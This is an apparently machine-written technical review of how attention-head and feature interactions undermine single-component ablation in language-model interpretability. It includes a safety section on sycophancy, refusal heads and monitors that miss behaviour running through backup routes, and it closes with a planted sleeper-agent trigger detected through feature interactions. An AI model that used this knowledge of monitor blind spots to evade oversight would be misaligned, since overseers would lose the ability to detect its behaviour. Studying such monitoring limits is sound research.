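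Trees find an interaction easily only if its members also matter separately, because a tree splits on one variable at a time. Butler and colleagues call this property hierarchy and tested it on film reviews and captioned images. For each of the largest interactions, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also among the largest. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets were. On these tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The tests covered only words and image patches, so they don't show whether attention heads have the same hierarchy.

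A pure interaction breaks the assumption. In reciprocal sign epistasis, ablating A may do 1 unit of damage when B is in place and −1 when B is missing. If masks remove each component half of the time, both have an average damage of zero, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve a tree's fit. In simulations with ten random five-way interactions and no lower-order effects, the trees performed poorly. Changing the ablation rate can help. If masks remove B with probability q, A's average damage is 1 − 2q, which is 0.5 when q is 0.25.

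### Interactions between heads in Llama-3.1-8B

In their pruning experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Butler and colleagues tested three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions under 5,000 random masks, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then pruned heads using the fitted trees and measured accuracy on the remaining 111 questions. For comparison, they also chose heads using an additive lasso model and by taking the best of 5,000 random selections.

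Butler and colleagues' conference poster gives the gains over the competing methods and the variance that the fitted model assigns to each kind of effect:

| Layers | Gain in accuracy when keeping 50%, 66% or 83% of heads | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2 to 11 points | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 1 to 6 points | 67% | 23% | 10% |
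| 30–32 | 1 to 3 points | 51% | 39% | 10% |

All nine gains are positive, but most are small. One question is worth 0.9 points, so the gains in the last three layers amount to one to three questions. The largest gain is in the first three layers, even though interactions account for the least variance there.

The rise in within-layer interactions, from 8% to 39%, is more striking. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, conclude that heads in early layers mostly contribute independently. But part of the within-layer share may arise because the researchers compensated for removed heads by scaling up the others in the same layer. With 16 of 32 heads in place, the scaling factor is 2. Removing one more raises it to 32/15, which increases the output of every remaining head in that layer by about 7%. This creates interactions even between heads that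 are otherwise independent. The same scaling applies at every depth, so it doesn't explain the rise unless later layers are more sensitive to it. Repeating the experiment without scaling would settle how much the scaling contributes.

Bair and colleagues compared their additive method with ProxySPEX on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. Ablating five heads that ProxySPEX chose from layers 14 to 16, using 500 masks, lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. Ablating five that the additive method chose from the whole model, using 300 masks, lowered it by 41.1. They conclude that finding task-specific heads doesn't require modelling interactions. That seems right for this purpose, but ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of masks, and the test measures how well a method finds important heads, not how well it predicts what happens when particular heads fail together.

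### Hessian-vector products

A researcher who can calculate gradients can estimate interactions without ablating anything. Partial ablation gives each component i a variable tᵢ that controls how much it is ablated. The Hessian is the table of the score's second derivatives hᵢⱼ with respect to tᵢ and tⱼ. If hᵢⱼ stays constant as i and j are ablated, their interaction at full ablation is −hᵢⱼ.

Calculating the whole table at once would take a lot of compute, but a Hessian-vector product gives one row. The researcher first computes the slope of the score with respect to tⱼ, then differentiates that slope with respect to all the other dials. If the score is xy, with x = 3 and y = 1, and ablation sets a component to zero, the score becomes 3(1 − s)(1 − t), where s and t are the dials for x and y. Its slope with respect to t is −3(1 − s), whose derivative with respect to s is 3. The predicted interaction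 is −3, which is exact.

Zhang and Wang (2026) say in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that one product takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, which computes an ordinary gradient. A product taken over all the dials together returns a whole row, so 144 products per prompt are enough for all 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small. This is fewer than Zhang and Wang suggest, since they say the number of products needed to measure all pairs is proportional to n².

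Their own experiments use curvature to correct estimates for single components. Attribution patching approximates the effect of a patch as the slope times the size of the change, and the correction adds half the curvature times the change squared. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, the correction reduced the error for the five most important heads from 18.1% to 12.0% of the range of true effects. Splitting the patch into five steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each step reduced it to 3.0%. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot, raising the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

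A large correction relative to the original estimate also suggests that the estimate is unreliable. For head 4.11 in GPT-2, the ratio of correction to estimate was 1.32, above Zhang and Wang's threshold of 0.3. Attribution patching ranked this head 27th, and the correction moved it to 12th, closer to its rank of 7th by true effect.

Estimates of interactions have the same problem with large changes. Curvature at the intact network could miss most of an interaction that appears only near full ablation, like the one between the two DNABERT-2 rows. Hessian-vector products can suggest which pairs to test, but confirming an interaction requires fully ablating the pair.

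For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Approximate cost | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate every pair | 10,441 runs | Interactions of three or more heads |
| Every combination of ten heads | 1,024 runs | Anything outside the ten |
| Additive regression | Hundreds of runs | All interactions |
| Regression with pair terms | Hundreds to thousands of runs | Larger interactions, and pairs seldom removed together |
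| SPEX | 27,500 runs | Jobs shared among many heads |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 to 8,000 runs | Interactions whose members have no separate effects |
| Hessian-vector products | 144 products per prompt | Thresholds, and interactions of three or more heads |

### Mechanistic Tomography

Erramilli combines several of these methods in a procedure that starts with a simple model and adds to it only when its predictions fail:

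1. Estimate one effect per component, from gradients if they are available and otherwise from random masks.
2. Use these effects to predict held-out interventions of the size that matters in practice.
3. If the predictions are wrong mainly in scale, multiply them all by one fitted constant.
4. If the remaining error is larger than the measurement noise, add pair terms, and keep them only if they reduce the held-out error reproducibly.
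5. If that isn't enough, reconsider what counts as a component.

Step 3 needs few interventions. Erramilli used 72 to fit the constant that raised R² from 0.818 to 0.960 in his small transformer, but using only eight gave 0.948. A sparse regression on random interventions did only slightly better, at 0.969. A constant fitted on other batches of text worked just as well.

To test step 4, Erramilli built an artificial system with 64 components and four effects: two single effects, one interaction between components with no separate effects, and one redundant pair. The 64 components and their 2,016 possible pairs gave 2,080 candidate terms. He used orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the term that best matches the unexplained part of the scores and then refits all chosen terms. This method found the right pairs and predicted held-out scores accurately with 64 to 72 measurements,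 depending on the size of the intervention. Methods without pair terms stayed below an R² of 0.5 even with 256 measurements.

Combining gradients with Hessian-vector products took only 12 to 24 products, but this result is less informative because the artificial system was exactly quadratic, so its curvature never changed. For smaller interventions, the method still identified the right pairs at five times the noise level at which its predictions became unreliable. A researcher can therefore know which components interact without knowing how much damage removing them together would do.

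In GPT-2 small, Erramilli ran 240 masks that removed different numbers of name movers, backups and negative name movers. The starting model had a separate curve for each group, relating the number of missing heads to the damage. He then added interactions between the groups:

| Interactions included | Average error in logit difference | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Name movers and backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
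| Name movers and negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

Including the interaction between name movers and their backups barely improves the predictions, even though the interaction is more than one unit of logit difference when both groups are removed entirely. Few of the masks came close to removing both groups, so the interaction had little effect on the average error. The point at which the procedure stops therefore depends on which masks the researcher holds out, and a stopping rule based only on average error could discard the best-known interaction in the circuit. The procedure can also stop before adding any interactions, as it did for a measure of refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the scaled additive model was accurate enough.

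### A protocol for a new model

For a model with 1,024 heads and a task with 400 prompts, the following plan takes about 4,000 runs instead of more than half a million.

1. **Fix the measurement.** Choose the score, the replacement value, the smallest interaction that matters and the ablation rates before looking at any results. As Asiaee points out, changing the distribution of prompts or interventions changes the claim. Use half of the prompts for choosing components and fitting models, and keep the other half for testing.

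2. **Choose about 40 components.** Ablate every head once, and fit an additive regression to 300 random masks of the whole model. Take the strongest heads from both lists. Then ablate the top five together, test every other head again, and add the heads whose effects have grown the most, since these may be backups. Include ten random heads as a control. This step takes about 2,350 runs, and it can still miss a group of heads that matter only when several of them fail together.

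3. **Run the masks.** Forty components have only 780 pairs, so ablate them all. Add 600 random masks, half with 10% of the 40 missing and half with 30%, and hold out a third of them. Also hold out about 20 masks that remove whole groups, such as all the heads with a similar role, because random masks almost never do this.

4. **Measure the noise floor.** Run the held-out masks on the second half of the prompts as well. Each mask now has two measurements of damage, and half the average squared difference between them estimates the error variance of one measurement. No model can be expected to predict the new measurements with a smaller average squared error than this.

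5. **Compare models on the held-out masks.** Start with the sum of the single damages, then multiply it by one constant, then fit one effect per component, then add pair terms. These are the same four steps as in the DNABERT-2 experiment. Boosted trees can serve as a fifth model that allows larger interactions. Calculate the difference in error between two models on each mask, and resample both masks and prompts to get a confidence interval. Keep the results for 10%, 30% and whole-group masks separate.

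6. **Stop at the simplest adequate model.** A model is adequate if its error is close to the noise floor for every kind of mask, or if the next model improves on it by less than a margin set in advance. If pair terms still leave too much error, take the ten components involved in the worst predictions and run all 1,024 combinations.

7. **Confirm the interactions.** Measure the 20 strongest pairs again on the second half of the prompts. Because the first half determined which pairs to test, the correction is for 20 tests instead of 780, and an interaction needs to be 3.0 standard errors from zero instead of 4.0.

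8. **Report the failures as well as the successes.** Give the number of components and pairs tested, the rule for choosing them, the results for the control heads, and each model's error beside the noise floor. A finding of additivity should state its limits, for example that effects add up to within 0.1 of a logit when up to 30% of these 40 heads are missing.

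## What single-component ablation can and cannot support in safety work

Safety researchers use ablation to find out whether a model relies on a suspicious component, whether removing a component would stop a harmful behaviour, which components a monitor should read, and whether an explanation has left anything out. They often draw one of four conclusions from the effects of single ablations, but each can be wrong if components interact.

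| Conclusion | Interaction that would break it | Measurement that would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating it changed nothing, so the model doesn't use it | Super-additive: a backup covers the loss | Ablate it again with the main components already missing |
| Ablating it removed the behaviour, so the behaviour lives there | Sub-additive: it supplies another component, or keeps one from doing harm | Ablate it together with other components that seem essential, then put back the specific information it carried |
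| These components rank highest, so watch these | Any interaction that changes the ranking once other components are missing | Ablate the whole list, then rank the remaining components again |
| The listed effects account for the behaviour, so the explanation is complete | Interactions with unlisted components, or interactions that cancel in the total | Predict held-out joint ablations, including ones that remove everything on the list |

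### Components whose ablation changes nothing

If ablating a component of an intact model has no effect, the model does not need that component on the prompts tested. The model may still use it in other circumstances, because ablating a dormant backup also has no effect.

Adding up the effects of separate ablations can produce an error large enough to mispredict the model's answer. On one template of the indirect object task, Erramilli found that ablating GPT-2's name movers and their backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.869, while the two separate effects summed to 0.813. If the model had initially favoured the right name by 1.5, a figure Erramilli chose for illustration, the sum would predict that the right name still led by 0.69, but the wrong name would actually lead by 0.37. A developer could make the same mistake when predicting whether a model would still refuse a request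 after losing two groups of components. This is an analogy from a name-completion task, however, and refusal needs its own measurements.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a safety-related behaviour in which a model tends to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, 948 situations involving social pressure. They ran each situation with a neutral system prompt and with three others that set up warm, flattering and conflict-avoiding personas. They then found the directions in the residual stream that distinguished each persona from the neutral run.

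Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the flattering persona's effect on behaviour, 86% of the warm persona's and 40% of the conflict-avoiding persona's. But removing 32 directions from a run with the persona changed the model's next-token predictions at most 6.3% as much as zeroing the whole layer did. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the personas redundantly.

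Backups would produce this pattern, since restoring one has a large effect and removing one has a small effect. But the percentages have different denominators. Zeroing a layer disrupts much more than just sycophancy, so 6.3% of that disruption could be a large part of the persona's effect. The ablation also removed the directions from only one layer at a time and only at the last token, so later layers could still get the same information from earlier tokens. A clearer test would remove the directions from every layer and position at once and measure how sycophantic the answers are.

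*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of questions a model can't answer with refusals of harmful requests. Ablating heads that contribute to both kinds had smaller and less consistent effects than ablating heads specific to knowledge-based refusals, and sometimes shifted the model slightly in the opposite direction. The shared heads may matter less, they may compensate for one another, or the specific heads may compensate for them. Ablating the shared heads when the specific heads are already ablated would help distinguish these explanations.

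A joint ablation can also have a small effect for reasons unrelated to backup. It tests for backup only if the ablated components act on the same prompts. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, to find features in layer 9 of GPT-2 that each respond to one particular name in the indirect object task. Ablating one feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and did almost nothing on other prompts. With fifteen features ablated together, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. If each feature serves a different name, only one of the fifteen matters on any given prompt, so this result is little evidence about whether they cover for one another.

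If a component seems useless when ablated alone, ablating it again with the important components already removed can reveal that it is a backup for them. This test can miss a component that matters only when some other set is removed. Showing that a component never matters requires a total Sobol index or a similar measurement over many combinations.

### Components whose ablation removes the behaviour

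Ablating a component can remove a behaviour that the component didn't produce. In the indirect object task, ablating head 8.6 of GPT-2 small does more damage than ablating any other head, but 8.6 only influences the heads that write the answer. When components act in series like this, ablating any one of them disrupts the behaviour, so single ablations would make every component in the series look like its source.

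Interference can make single-component ablation even more misleading. Ablating row 161 in SmolLM2-1.7B raises the loss sharply, but ablating row 749 as well brings it almost back to normal. Row 161 therefore didn't hold much of the model's ability to predict text, even though ablating it alone might suggest that it did.

A developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge or a harmful persona has the same problem, because a model that stops showing a behaviour after an ablation may still have what it needs to produce it. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviours can often return while the targeted features stay close to their suppressed values.

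Jointly ablating components that seem essential can reveal how they interact. If ablating two components does no more damage than ablating one, they may form a chain. If it does less damage than ablating one of them alone, they probably oppose each other.

A behaviour can also disappear because the ablation puts the network in a state it never normally reaches. This happened in one of the compiled transformers that Erramilli used to detect A followed by B. Its residual stream has one entry for "true" and another for "false", and the two are never both zero in normal use. Zeroing these and the related entries lowered the R² of the predicted output from 1.00 to −0.51, which is worse than always guessing the average. Part of this drop is an artefact of the abnormal state.

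Erramilli then reconstructed the missing information and wrote it back. A reconstruction that treated the previous and current symbols separately restored R² to only about 0.55. Adding the product of the two restored it to 1.00. This is stronger evidence about what the output depends on, because adding one specific piece of information repaired the output. He wrote the information back just before the output, so the result doesn't show that an earlier repair would survive the rest of the computation.

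Researchers can sometimes change a behaviour without knowing where it resides. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads in reasoning models that weaken the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. Ablating 3% of these heads reduced the probability of a harmful output to below 10%. The experiment measured the group's joint effect, so this result doesn't assume additivity. According to the paper, ablating many heads can make text generation collapse, so experiments like this also need a check on unrelated abilities. The paper reports results on reasoning tasks as well as safety tasks.

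### Watching the components that rank highest

Ranking components by single ablation can help choose the few that a monitor reads while a model is in use, but the ranking can depend on the method. In the indirect object task, noising and denoising rank different heads highest, and each misses heads that the other finds.

The highest-ranked heads can also be a small part of a much larger group that does the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model with ablating the whole community of heads around them. The test measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Ablating the five heads removed only 4.7% of this gain in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. In four other models, the five heads mattered by themselves. The effects in those models were sub-additive, meaning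 that the damage from ablating the five heads and the damage from ablating the rest of the community added up to well over the damage from ablating the whole community.

In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, and ablating it removed 97.1% of the gain. Ablating a comparison set that shared 222 of those heads removed 90.5%, while ablating an equally large set from outside the community removed 2.9%. The community as a whole is important, but no short list of heads could represent it well. This evidence concerns copying random tokens, and a monitor for deception would have the same problem only if the heads responsible for deception were as widely distributed.

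Jain and colleagues compared single and joint ablations of heads that are active during sycophancy. They measured damage as KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, between the model's next-token predictions with and without the ablation. These are their results for the warm persona, with 22.9 standing for head 9 of layer 22:

| Heads ablated together | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Ratio |
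|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 |
| Top six heads | 0.0057 | 0.0322 | 0.18 |
| Top ten heads | 0.0696 | 0.0723 | 0.96 |

They call the pairs with ratios above 1 synergistic and describe the heads in those with ratios below 1 as backups that can substitute for each other. But backups would give ratios above 1.

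The measure itself can produce these ratios without any interaction in the logits. For small changes, KL divergence is approximately proportional to the square of the change in the logits. Suppose ablating two heads changes the logits by exactly the sum of their separate changes. Then

joint effect ≈ K₁ + K₂ + 2r·√(K₁·K₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the single effects and r is the correlation between the two sets of logit changes. If K₁ and K₂ are equal, the ratio of the joint effect to the sum is 1 + r, which can be anything from 0 to 2. All six pair ratios are in this range. A ratio of 1.74 could come from two heads that push the logits in similar directions, and a ratio of 0.16 from two that push in nearly opposite ones.

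The results for heads 22.10 and 22.11 support the second explanation. Their single effects sum to 0.019, so at least one of them is 0.0095 or more, but the joint effect is 0.004. With the head that has the larger effect already ablated, ablating the other must therefore have moved the predictions back towards the original. Two heads with opposing effects would do this, but backups or a simple chain would not. Repeating the calculation with logits would show how much interaction remains.

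Whatever their cause, these ratios show that single effects on this scale poorly predict joint ones. Summing the individual effects of the top six heads would overestimate the effect of ablating them together nearly sixfold. Ablating the top ten heads together changed the predictions only 4.4% as much as zeroing the full layer for the warm persona, and less than 2% as much for the other two. However, the measure counts any change in the next token, including changes unrelated to sycophancy, and all the results come from one model.

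Rankings made without ablation can be worse at identifying which components affect the output. When Jain and colleagues switched the model to a sycophantic persona, head 26.12's attention pattern changed more than that of any other head they examined, but removing the head barely affected the output. Ablating head 30.7 had the effect most specific to sycophancy, yet the head did not stand out on any of their six attention measurements. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for the choice between declining a question and answering it wrongly. It ranks seven features by how strongly they distinguish the two responses, and the only one that writes the opening word that carries the causal effect ranks fourth.

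Measuring interactions improves predictions, but it may not improve the choice of components. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) used prediction models to choose heads in GPT-2 small whose ablation would lower the logit difference by a given amount. Adding interactions between groups of heads to an additive model reduced the average error in predicted effects from 0.486 to 0.395. But the ablations chosen using interactions missed their targets by an average of 1.015, compared with 1.016 for the additive model.

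This is because the models predicted each ablation's average effect, while the target applied to every prompt. An ablation that always lowers the logit difference by 1 has the same average effect as one that lowers it by 2 on half of the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, but only the first meets a target of 1 on every prompt. In a follow-up test with that target, using a model trained to predict how far each ablation would miss the target reduced the average miss from 1.093 to 0.891, compared with exactly 1 for ablating nothing. With a target of 0.5, ablating nothing came closer on average than any of the models' choices.

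A ranking of components for a monitor should use the quantity the monitor will act on, measured on individual prompts. The researcher can then ablate all the listed components together, compare the damage with that from random lists of the same size, and rank the remaining components again. Backup routes may also matter when nothing has been ablated, since GPT-2's backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text. A monitor that reads only the main route could miss behaviour produced through a backup route.

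### Explanations whose effects seem to add up

The measured effects of individual components can add up to the whole behaviour even when the list leaves some components out. This can happen because interactions cancel in the total or involve only components that are inactive in the intact network. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which a complete circuit should respond to further ablation in the same way as the full model.

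Gong and colleagues applied this test to the indirect object task. They measured how much the logit difference falls when the three name movers are removed, first in the full model and then in a circuit with every other head ablated. The circuit's incompleteness is the gap between these two measurements, where 0 is ideal.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
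| With the documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the eight heads that CoAx ranks highest | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that have the largest effects once the name movers are missing | 0.18 |

Selecting heads that become more important after the name movers are ablated roughly halved the gap. Selecting heads with large effects after that ablation gave the lowest score, but those heads matched the documented backups less well. When Gong and colleagues ablated them together with the name movers, the logit difference was 1.71 away from the result of ablating the documented backups and name movers.

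The corresponding distance for CoAx's heads was 0.99. Based on the other figures Gong and colleagues report, leaving the backups out entirely would give about 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, so 0.99 seems not to be the close match they describe. CoAx's heads do come closer than random ones in their effect on the full set of predictions. A good incompleteness score therefore shows that a circuit responds correctly to one particular ablation, but not that it contains the right heads. Testing several kinds of joint ablation would make it less likely that a circuit with the wrong heads scores well by coincidence.

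### An additive model of refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B

Additive effects predicted changes in refusal very accurately in one of Erramilli's experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. For each of eight layers between layer 5 and layer 26, inclusive, he found the direction that distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones at the last token. He then pushed the activations along various combinations of these directions, rather than ablating components. He measured refusal by comparing the log probabilities of four typical openings of a refusal with those of four typical openings of a compliant answer. The prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench and safe but risky-looking requests from XSTest, both public collections.

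Erramilli measured 401 combinations of pushes. He fitted his models on pushes of strength 0.5 and 1.0 and tested them at strength 0.75 on 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts. The additive model had 20 parameters, including corrections for push strength, and predicted the changes with an R² of 0.983. A second model with terms for all 28 pairs of directions had an R² of 0.984 and a slightly larger average error.

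This is good evidence that pair terms weren't needed for this particular prediction. If interactions between layers were large everywhere, the additive model would have failed. Several features of the experiment limit how far the result generalises, however:

- **The changes were small.** The additive model's root-mean-square error was 0.0047. With an R² of 0.983, this implies that the measured changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.036. If these figures are in units of log probability, a typical push changed the odds of refusal against compliance by about 4%. Interactions shrink faster than single effects as interventions get weaker, so this is where additivity is most likely.
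- **The test strength lay between the two training strengths.** The result doesn't show how well the model would predict stronger pushes or the complete removal of a direction.
- **The additive model used fitted effects.** Erramilli estimated them from many combinations of pushes. Adding up the effects of eight single pushes is a different method, and it could be less accurate.
- **The score covers only the first generated token.** The model wrote no answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether its actual refusals changed.

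The comparison between the two models also leaves some uncertainty. The 95% interval for the improvement from pair terms runs from −3.6% to 5.7%, and its upper end is just above the 5% that Erramilli had decided in advance would matter. He treats the result as a reason to stop adding terms, but not as proof that the two models are equally good.

His *ObserverBench* experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result. The model had to copy a value from earlier in the prompt. Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by their attention to the right value, ablated the top 32 one at a time, and chose eight of them. Replacing all eight with their average outputs lowered the score by 3.45, compared with 0.17 for matched control heads. He then ran all 256 combinations of the eight, fitted statistical models to half of the results, and tested them on the rest. The additive model had an average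 error of 0.121, and adding terms for the 28 pairs of heads reduced it to 0.040.

Adding pair terms removed two thirds of the additive model's error. But that error was only about 3.5% of the damage from ablating all eight heads, so the additive model was already accurate enough for many purposes. Choosing heads by their individual effects excludes any dormant backup heads, so the test probably understates the interactions in the whole model.

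The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one needed pair terms. One pushed activations slightly along directions related to refusal, and the other fully ablated heads involved in copying. Fully removing the refusal directions in every combination would help show whether the size of the intervention or the behaviour explains the difference.

### Feature interactions as an error term in a proof

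*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) takes a more formal approach to completeness. Its premise is that someone who understands a model should be able to prove that it performs well. The obvious proof is to run the model on every input in a dataset, which gives an exact answer but takes the most computation. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to guarantee nearly the same performance with less computation. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee.

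The proposed explanation is a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The proof starts by comparing the model's true activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, then limits how far apart they can be in each layer:

error after layer l ≤ K·(error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l.

K is the greatest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The new error is the gap between what the layer does to the reconstructed activations and what the crosscoder predicts for the next layer. The proof divides this gap in two by processing each feature separately and adding up the results:

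new error ≤ ‖layer's output for all features together − sum of its outputs for single features‖ + ‖that sum − crosscoder's prediction‖.

The first term is an interaction. It would be zero if the features passed through the layer independently, and it grows with the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects.

For MLP layers, the paper turns this term into a measure for pairs of features. At each neuron, the feature with the largest input is called dominant, and every other feature counts as a source of error. The interaction of feature j with the dominant feature at neuron k is

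‖wₖ‖ · |xⱼₖ| / N,

where xⱼₖ is what feature j contributes to the neuron's input, wₖ is the set of weights that carry the neuron's output back to the residual stream, and N is a scaling constant for the layer.

This metric measures how large an interaction could be, rather than how large it is. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, and two features contribute 3 and 1 to the input. The output is 4, the sum of the outputs for each feature alone, so there is no interaction. If the second feature contributes −1 instead, the output is 2, while the separate outputs are 3 and 0, so the interaction is −1. The metric gives the same value in both cases because it uses only the magnitude of the second contribution. It is therefore useful for guarantees, which must allow for the worst case, but a high value doesn't show that joint ablation would be non-additive. Still, ablations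 based on the metric gave qualitatively similar results to those based on the Shapley–Taylor index, which takes far more computation.

The paper's guarantees for whole models are too loose to be informative, partly because errors multiply from layer to layer. If each layer can triple an error, an error of 0.1 grows to 8.1 after four more layers. The paper obtains meaningful limits only for individual MLP layers, and it has no equivalent metric yet for attention or normalisation. So the method can't currently certify that any language model is safe, or even that it performs well.

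The interaction term has a more immediate use as a training penalty. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Penalising the other features' contributions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, though stronger penalties made the reconstruction worse. One crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63% of its full reconstruction's performance when only the dominant feature was kept at each second-layer neuron. An ordinary crosscoder retained 10%. Some of the interactions in an explanation therefore depend on the features it uses, and training can reduce them.

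The paper also tested the metric on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The model was a 33-million-parameter version of the story-writing model that repeated a hostile phrase after a particular word. Features interacted more strongly on the trigger and on part of the hostile phrase than on most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data included neither the trigger nor the phrase. MacLeod and colleagues had suggested that unexpected interactions could warn developers of this kind of behaviour, and this experiment is a first step towards testing this idea.

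We can't yet conclude much from this result about deception in a large model. The researchers planted a single trigger with an obvious response, and the comparison covers 1,024 tokens. A useful warning system would also need a low rate of false alarms, since ordinary text contains many tokens with strong interactions. A much harder test would measure that rate on several hidden behaviours, in models where the person running the monitor doesn't know the trigger.
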